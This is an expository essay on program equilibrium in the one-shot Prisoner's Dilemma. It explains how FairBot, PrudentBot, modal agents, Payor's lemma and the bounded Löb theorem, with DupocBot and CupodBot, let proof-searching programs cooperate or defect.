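Löb's theorem made Benson-Tilsen's agent take $5 when it could have had $10. In a program game, the same theorem can lead two programs to the better of two outcomes. The standard example is FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues study in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. The same six researchers also wrote a shorter workshop version, *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014). FairBot's code is short:

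```
if PA proves "my opponent cooperates with me":
    return C
else:
    return D
```

LaVictoire and colleagues give their programs an oracle, like the one in Slepnev's model of UDT, that reveals whether PA proves a statement. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* replaces the oracle with a proof search of limited length, which a computer could carry out.

FairBot never gets the sucker's payoff if PA is sound. It cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and a sound system proves only truths.

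A FairBot can cooperate with a defector even if its proof system is consistent. Suppose it searches for proofs in PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This system is consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a PA proof of PA's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Suppose also that the opponent cooperates if and only if PA proves that 0 = 1. The FairBot's system proves that the opponent cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates. But PA doesn't prove that 0 = 1, so the opponent defects and the FairBot gets −1.

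### Löb's theorem and its proof

It is harder to see what two FairBots do against each other. Both cooperate if each finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both defect if neither finds one. Both outcomes seem consistent, as they did for two CopyBots.

Löb's theorem decides between them. It states that **if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ**. So PA can prove □φ → φ, the claim that φ is true if PA proves it, only when PA already proves φ. If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case.

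The proof uses three facts about provability in PA:

- **Necessitation:** If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. A proof is a finite object, and PA can carry out the calculation that checks it.
- **Distributivity:** PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ, we can join them and add ψ as the last line.
- **Internal necessitation:** PA proves □φ → □□φ. In other words, PA can prove that a provable statement is provably provable.

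Necessitation does not mean that PA proves φ → □φ. Some sentences are true without being provable, so this implication can fail.

Now suppose PA proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence ψ for which PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). In words, ψ is equivalent to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". PA proves each of these lines:

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 1 by necessitation and distributivity.
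3. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 2 by distributivity.
4. □ψ → □□ψ, by internal necessitation.
5. □ψ → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □ψ → φ, from line 5 and the assumption that □φ → φ.
7. ψ, from line 6 and the other half of the equivalence.
8. □ψ, from line 7 by necessitation.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

A similar argument using the sentence "if this sentence is true, then φ" would seem to prove any φ, which is Curry's paradox. Löb's argument avoids this paradox because line 6 needs a separate reason to move from □φ to φ. PA provides none for most sentences, but for two FairBots, their code provides one.

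### Why two FairBots cooperate

Call the programs A and B. Let a be the sentence "A cooperates with B", and let b be "B cooperates with A". From the source code, PA can prove

a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a.

Let e be the sentence "a and b", which means that both agents cooperate. If PA proves e, it also proves a and b separately, so □e implies both □a and □b. A's code makes it cooperate if □b holds, and B's code makes it cooperate if □a holds. This reasoning can be formalised in PA, so PA proves □e → e. By Löb's theorem, PA proves e.

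Both programs therefore cooperate, and neither runs the other. If we replace φ with e, the nine lines above outline a proof that the programs can find, although it would be far longer in the language of arithmetic. An ordinary program that checks all proofs in order would find it after finitely many steps. Mutual defection seemed possible only because we hadn't yet shown that such a proof exists.

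LaVictoire and colleagues credit the result to Slepnev. Levine finds it deeply surprising, because asking whether there could be a proof that there could be a proof seems to leave nowhere to start. Löb's theorem provides a starting point, a sentence ψ that appears in neither program.

The programs don't have to share any text and can even use proof systems that contradict each other. Suppose A searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and B searches in PA plus the axiom that it isn't. Each system contains all of PA, so a PA proof of e would satisfy both searches. PA can verify this, so PA again proves □e → e, and both programs cooperate. This B is the unsound FairBot that gets −1 above, so cooperating with other FairBots doesn't make a program safe.

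Löb's theorem can also lead to mutual defection. A RaifBot defects when it finds a proof of defection. Let d be the sentence "both RaifBots defect". A proof of d would make both defect, so PA proves □d → d and, by Löb's theorem, d. A commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) describes acting on a belief that the outcome will be bad as "harmful fatalism". FairBot's designer avoids this by making the program respond to proofs of cooperation instead.

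### Modal agents

The proof used nothing about the programs except the formulas a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a. Barasz and colleagues define a class of programs, called modal agents, that such formulas describe completely. A logical combination of statements about what PA can prove determines a modal agent's action. These statements can be about how the opponent acts towards the agent itself or towards certain simpler modal agents.

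More precisely, X is a modal agent if there is a formula F and a fixed list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

X(Z) ↔ F(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

Here X(Z) means "X cooperates with Z", and every variable in F must be inside a □. An agent that refers to no simpler agents has rank 0, and any other agent has a higher rank than the agents it refers to. FairBot has rank 0 and the formula □Z(X). CooperateBot always cooperates, so its formula is ⊤ (always true), and DefectBot always defects, so its formula is ⊥ (always false).

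CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it treats its exact copy differently from a copy with an added comment. Modal agents act the same way towards any two opponents that PA can prove always act alike.

We can reason about modal agents in a small logic called GL, after Gödel and Löb. It consists of propositional logic, necessitation, distributivity and one more axiom, □(□p → p) → □p, which is Löb's theorem written as a formula. If GL proves a formula, PA proves every sentence we get by replacing its letters with sentences of arithmetic. So we can work with a few short formulas instead of looking for long proofs in PA.

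### Evaluating a match level by level

To find out what two modal agents do, we assign each formula a truth value at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. "And", "or" and "not" work as usual within a level. The formula □φ is true at level n if φ is true at every level below n. There are no levels below 0, so every boxed formula, including □⊥, is true at level 0.

Each level above 0 agrees with PA's axioms about provability but represents a different supposition about PA's consistency. At level 0, PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At level 1, PA is consistent, but PA plus the statement that PA is consistent is inconsistent. PA can't disprove any of these suppositions, although they are all false if PA is sound.

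The procedure for a match is:

1. Set every boxed formula to true at level 0, and use the agents' formulas to calculate their actions.
2. At the next level, set each boxed formula to true if the formula inside the box was true at all earlier levels, and calculate the actions again.
3. Stop when no boxed formula changes its value, and read off the actions.

Every variable is inside a box, so the actions at each level depend only on the levels below. **Two modal agents therefore always have exactly one consistent outcome.** The underlying result is called the modal fixed-point theorem. By contrast, in the CopyBots' equations a = b and b = a, each action depended on the other at the same level.

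The procedure also has to end, because a boxed formula that becomes false stays false: the level where its contents failed remains below all later levels. If no boxed formula changes from one level to the next, the actions don't change either, so the following level will also be the same. A match with m different boxed formulas, counting boxes inside other boxes, therefore settles by level m. *Modal Combat for Games Other Than the Prisoner's Dilemma* also uses these levels and relies on a modal agent's behaviour eventually becoming constant.

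The settled values are the programs' real actions. In GL, every statement about such a match is equivalent to a combination of the statements □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥ and so on. The statement with n boxes is true below level n and false from level n upwards. If PA is sound, all these statements are in fact false, so any level high enough to make every one in the combination false gives the right answer.

Two FairBots satisfy a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a. Both boxes are true at level 0, so both programs cooperate there. The boxes therefore stay true at level 1, and both programs keep cooperating at every later level. For two RaifBots, each box contains the statement "my opponent defects". These boxes are also true at level 0, so both programs defect there and at every later level. Level 0 determines which solution we get, as the default action did with a step limit.

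Now let FairBot play ContrarianBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent does. Their formulas are a ↔ □b and b ↔ ¬□a:

| Level | □b | □a | FairBot (a) | ContrarianBot (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | D |
| 1 | false | true | D | D |
| 2 | false | false | D | C |
| 3 | false | false | D | C |

In this match, FairBot defects and ContrarianBot cooperates, so FairBot gets 3 and ContrarianBot gets −1. Without the boxes, the formulas would be the equations a = b and b = not-a, which have no solution. The boxes allow a solution because ContrarianBot can cooperate even though PA can't prove that it does. FairBot has no proof that ContrarianBot cooperates, so it defects. ContrarianBot then has no proof that FairBot cooperates, so it cooperates.

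The levels also show which system can prove each result. PA proves a statement about a match exactly when it is true at every level. To prove a statement that is true only from level n onwards, we need PA+n. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. ContrarianBot's cooperation first appears at level 2 and holds at every later level, so PA+2 proves it, but PA+1 does not.

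Arbital's *Modal combat* describes this kind of evaluation as quick, even though the agents need a halting oracle. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that calculates the result from the agents' formulas. The program doesn't need an oracle, because the formulas already contain all the information the agents would get by searching for proofs.

### PrudentBot

Like the grounded FairBot, FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot instead of exploiting it. Barasz and colleagues argue that it's easy to feel too much sympathy for CooperateBot. Suppose you have a cold and are deciding whether to go out and risk infecting people. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it might cause an outbreak, but this is very unlikely. Technically, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates by not mutating, and you would cooperate by spreading it. Few people would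 infect their friends for that reason.

PrudentBot exploits such opponents while still cooperating with FairBot. In its original form, it checks its two conditions for cooperating in different proof systems:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The first condition prevents PrudentBot from being exploited, for the same reason as with FairBot. CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates with DefectBot, and PA+1, which is sound if PA is, cannot prove otherwise. PrudentBot therefore defects against it and gets 3.

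FairBot's game against DefectBot shows why the second condition needs PA+1. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it could also prove that DefectBot cooperates only if it were inconsistent. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to "PA is consistent". PA can't prove this by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, but PA+1 includes the consistency of PA as an axiom.

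So FairBot meets the second condition, and PA can verify that it does. The remaining formulas are p ↔ □f and f ↔ □p, where p and f mean that PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other. These are the formulas for two FairBots, so both programs cooperate. PrudentBot also cooperates with DefectBot only if PA is inconsistent, so two PrudentBots cooperate by the same argument. The row player's payoffs are:

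| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would defect against FairBot and against itself, because PA can't prove that either of them defects against DefectBot. Using a system stronger than PA+1 for the second condition would let it cooperate with more opponents. For example, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 defects against DefectBot only if PA+1 is consistent. PA+1 can't prove its own consistency, so the standard PrudentBot defects against this FairBot. A PrudentBot that used PA+2 for the second condition would cooperate with it, and would be no easier to exploit because the first condition hasn't changed.

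Something like the reference to DefectBot is necessary. Suppose a rank-0 agent X, which considers only how its opponent acts towards X itself, provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates with X, as CooperateBot does. Since X considers nothing else about its opponents, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. To tell the two apart, an agent has to consider how they treat a third party.

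### Why there is no best modal agent

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against every opponent in the table, but FairBot does better against some opponents outside it. For any program X, we can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. X can get at most 0 against this opponent, while another program can get 3. So no program gets the highest possible payoff against every opponent.

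Restricting the opponents to modal agents doesn't help. If two modal agents ever act differently towards some modal opponent, then some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates with an agent only if PA proves that the agent cooperates with DefectBot. TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against both FairBot and PrudentBot. The researchers doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, and think PrudentBot may be good enough for the modal agents we might expect to meet, but they have no formal definition of which opponents are natural.

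A second obstacle comes from programs that are not modal agents. JustBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Its formula is the same as FairBot's, so no modal agent can exploit it. But because JustBot checks only how an opponent treats FairBot, a program that compares source code can exploit it by cooperating with FairBot and defecting against everyone else. JustBot then cooperates and gets −1. A ranking based only on matches between modal agents would not reveal this weakness.

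Modal agents can also be too slow for one another. WaitFairBot with delay K is a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+K and cooperates only if PA+K is consistent. Its formula for its own action w towards an opponent that plays x is

w ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → x),

where □ᴷ stands for K boxes in a row. The first part is false at every level up to K, so no proof of w exists in PA+K or any weaker system. An ordinary FairBot requires a proof in PA, so it defects for every K. A FairBot that uses PA+3 cooperates with WaitFairBot if K is 0, 1 or 2, but not if K is 3 or more. Barasz and colleagues state that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. They left out the full proof because of its length.

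*Modal Combat for Games Other Than the Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that a game with one winner and one loser may have no equilibrium, even if players choose their modal agents at random. Modal agents can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so however a player randomises, some finite list contains the chosen agent with a probability of at least, say, 99%. The other player can find a modal agent that beats everything on that list, and so wins at least 99% of the time. In an equilibrium, both players would have to win that often, which is impossible because only one can win each game.

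In games with several good outcomes, such as the two cars at the narrow bridge, the natural versions of FairBot can't prove that they will coordinate until something has determined which outcome to aim for. Barasz and colleagues list this as an open problem. They also caution that their theorems don't yet show that intelligent, rational agents would cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, since the agents exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need extremely long computations.

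### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023) gives a shorter proof of cooperation, based on James Payor's lemma that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, x stands for "everyone in the group cooperates". The formula □x → x then means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The lemma applies to a group that cooperates whenever it verifies that it is trustworthy. PA proves each of these lines:

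1. x → (□x → x), because if x is true, anything implies it.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by necessitation and distributivity.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof needs neither internal necessitation nor the self-referential sentence ψ. Critch counts about six lines of logic in it, compared with about eighteen in an argument that first proves Löb's theorem.

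He applies the lemma to three agents, each with its own proof system that contains PA. Let x mean that all three cooperate, and write □ₑφ if all three systems prove φ. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves □ₑx → x. So if all three systems prove this statement, everyone cooperates, which gives

□ₑ(□ₑx → x) → x.

The operator □ₑ also obeys necessitation and distributivity, so the lemma applies and all three agents cooperate.

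A commenter on the post pointed out that, under this rule, if an agent can prove that no proof of x exists, then □ₑx is false, □ₑx → x is trivially true, and the agent cooperates even though the group won't. Payor replied that this can't happen, because a system can't prove that it has no proof of a given statement. If it could, it could also prove its own consistency.

This reply works when all the agents use the same system, but a stronger system can prove that a weaker one has no proof of x. Suppose there are two players, A uses PA+1, B's assigned system is PA, and B always defects. PA proves that x is false, so it could prove x only if it were inconsistent. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, and therefore that □ₑx is false. A cooperates and gets −1. Critch's theorem still holds, because it only covers groups in which everyone follows the rule, but his description of the cooperation as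 unexploitable needs a further condition on the proof systems.

Payor's own two-player rule doesn't have this problem if both programs use PA. Program A cooperates if PA proves "if A provably cooperates, then B cooperates", or in symbols

a ↔ □(□a → b).

In Payor's explanation, you examine your opponent's reasoning and assume that whenever the opponent checks whether you cooperate, it finds that you do. This assumption stops the regress after one step.

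To show that A can't be exploited, suppose it cooperates. Its action a is equivalent to □(□a → b), so internal necessitation gives □a, and then □□a. By distributivity, □(□a → b) and □□a give □b. So PA proves that B cooperates, and since PA is sound, B does. Conversely, if PA proves b, it also proves □a → b, which makes A cooperate. The rule therefore reduces to a ↔ □b, which is FairBot's formula. Payor's program makes the same moves as FairBot against every modal agent, but we prove that it cooperates in a different way.

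Löb's theorem requires PA to prove □x → x, while Payor's lemma requires it to prove □(□x → x) → x. Line 4 of Payor's proof derives the first from the second without Löb's theorem, so the lemma requires at least as much of the programs, but it assumes less about □. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma holds in every normal modal logic, meaning any modal logic that includes necessitation and distributivity.

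To prove Löb's theorem, suppose □x → x is true at every level, and consider the lowest level where x is false. Since x is true at all lower levels, □x is true at this one, so x must be true there after all. The argument fails if there is no lowest level where x is false. For Payor's lemma, suppose □(□x → x) → x is true at every level, but x is false at some level. Then □(□x → x) is false there, so at some lower level □x is true and x is false. Since x is false at that lower level, the same reasoning makes x false at a still lower one, which contradicts □x. This proof takes only two steps down, so it works even if the levels go down forever.

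The weaker requirements could matter for agents that use probabilities instead of proofs. By Löb's theorem, □(□x → x) and □x are equivalent in PA, so PA proves "if x is provable, then x is true" only if it already proves x. *Comparing Payor & Löb* points out that this can't be right for probabilities, because you can be confident that your estimate of a 1% chance of rain is accurate without expecting rain. The post also criticises cooperation based on Löb's theorem as fragile, because switching to a slightly stronger or weaker proof system can change the outcome even if you are confident that both are sound. PrudentBot's second condition is sensitive to the choice of proof system in this way.

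The post presents Payor's lemma as a more promising basis for reasoning under uncertainty, but its author had not found a way to turn the lemma into a general decision procedure. Critch's rule needs someone to specify in advance what counts as cooperation, so an agent facing an unfamiliar problem would first have to work out which joint outcome to aim for.

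## Limiting the length of the proof search

Without an oracle, FairBot has to check candidate proofs one after another, and it may never stop. If its opponent always defects, there is no proof of cooperation to find, so the search goes on for ever and FairBot never gets as far as defecting. The obvious remedy is to limit the length of the proofs. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the resulting program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Here is DupocBot(k):

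```
if S proves "my opponent cooperates with me" in at most k characters:
    return C
else:
    return D
```

S is the proof system the programs use, either PA or an extension of it. Proof length is measured in characters, not lines, because a single line could be too long for any computer to store.

With this limit, every search ends. In the Python version by Critch and colleagues, the program tries every string of up to k printable characters in alphabetical order. Python has 100 such characters, so even k = 10 means about 10²⁰ strings, which would take about 3,000 years to check at a billion per second. The order of the search doesn't affect the result, so a program that happened to try the right proof first would give the same answer in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a version with a cleverer search, written in Coq or a similar system, could play a copy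 of itself on an ordinary computer.

CupodBot(k) is the mirror image, and its name stands for "cooperate unless proof of defection":

```
if S proves "my opponent defects against me" in at most k characters:
    return D
else:
    return C
```

If S is sound, DupocBot(k), like FairBot, never cooperates with a program that defects against it, and CupodBot(k) never defects against a program that cooperates with it. Both facts hold for every k, and the limit matters only when a result depends on a search succeeding. CupodBot(10) cooperates with a program that always defects, because ten characters are too few to prove that the program defects. CupodBot(10⁹) can search proofs up to about 200,000 pages long, so it finds one and defects. Similarly, DupocBot(k) defects against a cooperator whose code is too complicated to analyse in k characters. To get cooperation from DupocBot, a programmer has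 to write a program whose cooperation is easy to prove.

### Why two copies seem bound to defect

Suppose two copies of DupocBot(k), A and B, play each other. A cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that B cooperates, and B cooperates only if it finds such a proof about A. A's proof therefore seems to need to contain B's proof, which would need to contain A's proof, and so on. A text of k characters can't contain another text of k characters plus anything else, so it looks as if both searches must fail and both programs defect.

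**For large enough k, the two copies cooperate**, though nearly everyone expects them to defect at first. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do. All of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation, such as that the programs will cooperate because it would be better for them. Critch and colleagues later put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% predicted defection after five minutes of discussion in small groups.

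A's proof doesn't have to contain B's proof, only show that it exists. The sentence "there is a proof of at most k characters" is short because it consists of a fixed part and the number k, which takes about lg k binary digits, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. For k = 10¹², that is 40 digits, although the proof the sentence refers to could have a trillion characters.

DupocBot(k) never considers what DupocBot(k − 1) would do, but some people also mistakenly try to work down to smaller values of k, as one might work back from the last round of a repeated game. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both occur, but for different values of k. If k is less than the length of the sentence that the programs are trying to prove, no proof can fit and they defect. Others notice that both outcomes look consistent and wrongly conclude that no short proof could settle which one occurs.

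For large k, two copies of CupodBot(k) each find a proof that the other defects, so both defect, although both would do better under mutual cooperation. This is surprising because CupodBot cooperates by default and so seems the friendlier program, and the same reasoning as before suggests that the two copies would find no proofs of defection and would cooperate. Two DupocBots or two CupodBots with large k play the opposite of their default, whereas two copiers that ran out of fuel played the default their programmer had chosen.

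Two companies might be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. Full disclosure of their rules could then lead both to defect. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions in this position to adopt rules more like DupocBot's before they disclose anything. The match between DupocBot(k) and CupodBot(k) was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it in 2026.

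### The bounded Löb theorem

Let p(k) be the statement "two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate". From the code, S proves □ₖp(k) → p(k). Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly, because it needs this implication for proofs of any length. Critch proved a version for limited proofs in 2016, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019. It covers any statement p(k) about a number k, and any computable limit m(k) that grows fast enough:

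- **Premise:** S proves "for all k, if p(k) has a proof of length at most m(k), then p(k)".
- **Conclusion:** There is a number k̂ such that S proves "for all k greater than k̂, p(k)".

For DupocBot, m(k) is k. The premise and the conclusion each need a single proof that covers all values of k. The theorem establishes that k̂ exists but doesn't give its value.

A version for one fixed k would be false. Let k be 1,000 and take the false sentence 0 = 1. There are finitely many texts of up to 1,000 characters, so S can verify that none of them proves 0 = 1. S therefore proves □₁₀₀₀(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and the fixed-k version would imply that S proves 0 = 1. This example fails when the premise has to cover all k, because S would then have to prove that 0 = 1 has no proof of any length. That would amount to proving that S is consistent, which S can't do if it is consistent.

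The theorem makes four assumptions about the proof system:

- **Computable functions:** S can express every computable function, as PA can.
- **Short numerals:** S can write the number k in about lg k symbols. Binary notation does this, but the usual notation of PA repeats a successor sign k times.
- **Abbreviations:** A proof can introduce an abbreviation for a long expression and use it afterwards, so that the expression counts only once.
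- **Checking its own proofs:** If a statement has a proof of n characters, S can prove in at most E(n) characters that this proof exists. S must also be able to prove this general fact about itself.

The 2016 version allows any computable function E, provided that m(k) grows fast enough to compensate. Critch and colleagues assume that E(n) = e·n for some constant e, so m(k) has to outgrow every multiple of lg k. They require only that m(k) exceed some multiple of lg k, which is too weak. If m(k) were half of lg k, a proof within the limit might not have room to write k. This doesn't affect their results, because those use limits of k or k/2.

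Critch considers the linear cost realistic because checking a line of a proof mostly means comparing it with the earlier lines it cites. In their system, Duclaux and colleagues replace this assumption with a polynomial bound proved in Lean, and they don't need abbreviations.

### Where the proof counts length

The proof follows the nine lines that prove Löb's theorem, with a limit on each box. For DupocBot, let m(k) = k and E(n) = e·n. We also need two intermediate limits, s and t. For large k, s must be much smaller than t, and t much smaller than k. In addition, s must grow faster than lg k. We can take s = √k and t = k^(3/4), rounded down. Below, a "small change" adds at most a constant times lg k to the proof length.

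1. A version of the diagonal lemma supplies a formula ψ(k) for which S proves, for all k at once, ψ(k) ↔ (□ₛψ(k) → p(k)).
2. This proof has a fixed length. To apply it to a particular k, we add a line with k filled in, so each instance has a proof that costs only small change.
3. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of length at most s. Joining it to the instance from step 2 gives a proof of □ₛψ(k) → p(k) of length s plus small change.
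4. S can check the supposed proof of ψ(k), so □ₛψ(k) has a proof of length e·s. For large k, this is less than t.
5. Joining the proofs from steps 3 and 4 gives a proof of p(k) of length s + t plus small change. For large k, this is less than k, so □ₖp(k) holds, and the premise gives p(k).
6. Steps 3 to 5 show that □ₛψ(k) → p(k) for all large k. By step 1, this is equivalent to ψ(k). Let N be the length of the whole argument up to here, written out in S. N doesn't depend on k.
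7. Filling in a particular k gives a proof of ψ(k) of length 2N + lg k plus a constant. For large k, this is less than s, so □ₛψ(k) holds.
8. Steps 6 and 7 give p(k).

The argument works because one proof covers all large k. Its length N is fixed, so it fits within the limit s in step 7 once s is large enough. The conclusion also has a single proof for all k above k̂. Filling in a particular k adds only about lg k characters, so DupocBot(k) finds a proof far shorter than its limit.

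The comparisons in steps 4, 5 and 7 are part of the reasoning inside S, so they must be provable in S, not just true. The proofs are routine for √k and k^(3/4), but the 2016 theorem requires only that m be computable and grow fast enough. Levine seems to have this in mind when he says that someone still has to establish "internal domination" for a specific proof system.

### Opponents that aren't copies

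The limit m(k) in the theorem can be smaller than the programs' own limit k, which helps when the programs are different. Suppose DupocBot(k) plays CIMCIC(k), which looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. A few more lines turn a proof that both cooperate into the proof each program is looking for. If these lines take c characters and we set m(k) = k/2, there is room for them whenever k is at least 2c. The theorem then applies, so the two programs cooperate for large k.

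Programs with very different limits may have trouble cooperating, because a proof about DupocBot(k) has to mention k. If k has more than j binary digits, DupocBot(j) may not be able to write k within its limit. Critch therefore makes the limit depend on the opponent. Against an opponent with ℓ characters of code, the program searches up to k + G(ℓ) characters, where G is an increasing function. A program is called fair if S can prove that it cooperates whenever such a search would succeed. Critch proves that any two fair programs cooperate once their limits are large enough, however their code is written. If the work of checking a proof grows linearly with its length, G(ℓ) = 6ℓ² + 1 is large enough. An opponent with 1,000 characters of code would add about six million characters to the limit.

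A similar result holds for programs that randomise. Suppose each program looks for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. Critch and colleagues show that, for large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random draws are independent. With q = 0.95, these probabilities are 90% and about 90.3%.

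The 2016 paper also uses the match to criticise causal decision theory. Suppose two copies of DupocBot(k) run on computers in separate rooms and print their actions at the same moment. Neither output affects the other, so a causal theorist might say that either program would do better to print D. But if S is sound, no program can print D while DupocBot(k) prints C, because a program that printed D would have different code, which DupocBot(k) would have read.

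### Why a failed search is hard to certify

A successful search produces a proof that S can check in about e·k characters. A failed search produces no comparable certificate, so S would have to prove the failure by going through every text of up to k characters, and that proof would be vastly longer than k.

This matters when one program's action depends on another program's search failing. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of CupodTrollBot(k), which looks for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly that of CupodBot(k), defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot(k), the statement is false and S is sound, so the search fails for every k and CupodTrollBot cooperates.

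DupocBot is now searching for a proof of a true statement. The usual proof would have to show that CupodTrollBot's search fails, and CupodTrollBot has the same limit k. If such a proof fits into k characters, both programs cooperate. If it doesn't, DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets −1. This match has no regress, since CupodTrollBot's action doesn't depend on what DupocBot does, so the only difficulty is the length of the proof.

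One might hope that S could always certify a failed search within the limit of the search itself. To show that it can't, Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot(k), which searches for a proof of its own defection:

```
if S proves "AntiBot(k) defects against AntiBot(k)"
        in at most k characters:
    return C
else:
    return D
```

Let AntiBot(k) play itself.

1. Suppose the search succeeds. Then AntiBot cooperates, so S has proved something false. This is impossible if S is sound.
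2. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects. The sentence that it was trying to prove is true.
3. Now suppose that whenever a search with limit k fails, S can prove in at most k characters that the program takes its default action. Then S can prove in at most k characters that AntiBot defects.
4. AntiBot's search would find this proof, which contradicts step 2.

So when a search for proofs of at most k characters fails, S can't always prove that it failed in k characters or fewer. S can still prove that AntiBot(k) defects, because this is a finite calculation, but every such proof is longer than k characters.

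### How long it takes to rule out a short contradiction

Let Con(n) be the statement that S cannot prove a contradiction in n characters or fewer. For each n, S can prove Con(n) by checking finitely many texts. The result of CupodTrollBot's match depends on the length of the shortest proof.

Suppose S had a contradiction slightly shorter than k. Anything follows from a contradiction, so S could also prove within k characters that DupocBot's code is CupodBot's. A proof that CupodTrollBot's search fails therefore gives a proof of Con(n) for some n slightly below k. Conversely, S can quickly refute the claim that the two codes are the same, so if CupodTrollBot's search succeeded, S would have a contradiction slightly longer than k. A proof of Con(n) for some n slightly above k therefore shows that the search fails. Apart from these small differences in length, DupocBot(k) cooperates if S can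 prove Con(k) in at most k characters, and otherwise defects.

AntiBot gives a lower bound on the length of a proof of Con(n). Suppose AntiBot's search found a proof of k characters that AntiBot defects. S could verify that proof in e·k characters and then use AntiBot's code to prove that AntiBot cooperates. Together, the two proofs would give a contradiction of about (e + 1)k characters. This argument takes only a few lines in S, so a proof of Con((e + 1)k) can be extended, with little extra length, to a proof that AntiBot(k) defects. We know that a proof that AntiBot(k) defects takes more than k characters, so a proof of Con(n) needs at least about n/(e + 1) characters.

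This lower bound is weaker if checking a proof takes more computation. Duclaux and colleagues prove a polynomial bound of degree 16 on the computation needed to check a proof in their system, so the same argument shows only that a proof of Con(n) needs at least n^(1/16) characters, up to a constant factor. They cite a general lower bound of the form n^ε, for some ε greater than 0, from unpublished work by Harvey Friedman in 1979 and a 1986 paper by Pavel Pudlák. To their knowledge, it is an open question whether Con(n) has a proof of length about n.

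The outcome depends on constant factors. If S could prove Con(n) in 0.99n characters, DupocBot(k) would find its proof for large k and cooperate with CupodTrollBot(k). If every proof needed at least 1.01n characters, DupocBot(k) would defect. A lower bound of n^ε allows both possibilities. An upper bound of some constant times n wouldn't settle the question either, unless we knew that the constant was below 1. The constant may also depend on how the system writes proofs and how we count their characters, so the match could turn out differently in two systems that prove the same theorems.

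PrudentBot avoids the unlimited version of this problem by checking its second condition in PA+1. The same method would help DupocBot. If it searched in S plus the axiom that S is consistent, it could derive Con(n) for any particular n in about lg n characters. But its opponents might use the stronger system too, and the same problem would then arise in that system. Duclaux and colleagues give all their programs the same system, so the only option left is a larger limit.

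### The missing threshold

The bounded Löb theorem guarantees that two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate when k is above some threshold k̂, but the proof doesn't calculate k̂. Duclaux and colleagues also prove that their thresholds exist without computing them. Below k̂, the theorem doesn't rule out the outcome switching back and forth as k grows.

In the proof sketch, step 7 requires s > 2N, step 4 requires t > e·s, and step 5 requires k > s + t. With the smallest s and t that work, and ignoring lower-order terms, k has to exceed about 2(e + 1)N. With invented figures of a million characters for N and 100 for e, a limit of about 200 million would be enough. If checking a proof of n characters took n¹⁶ characters instead of e·n, the limit would be more than 10¹⁰⁰. This particular proof begins to work at these limits, but the programs may cooperate at much smaller ones if there is a shorter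 proof.

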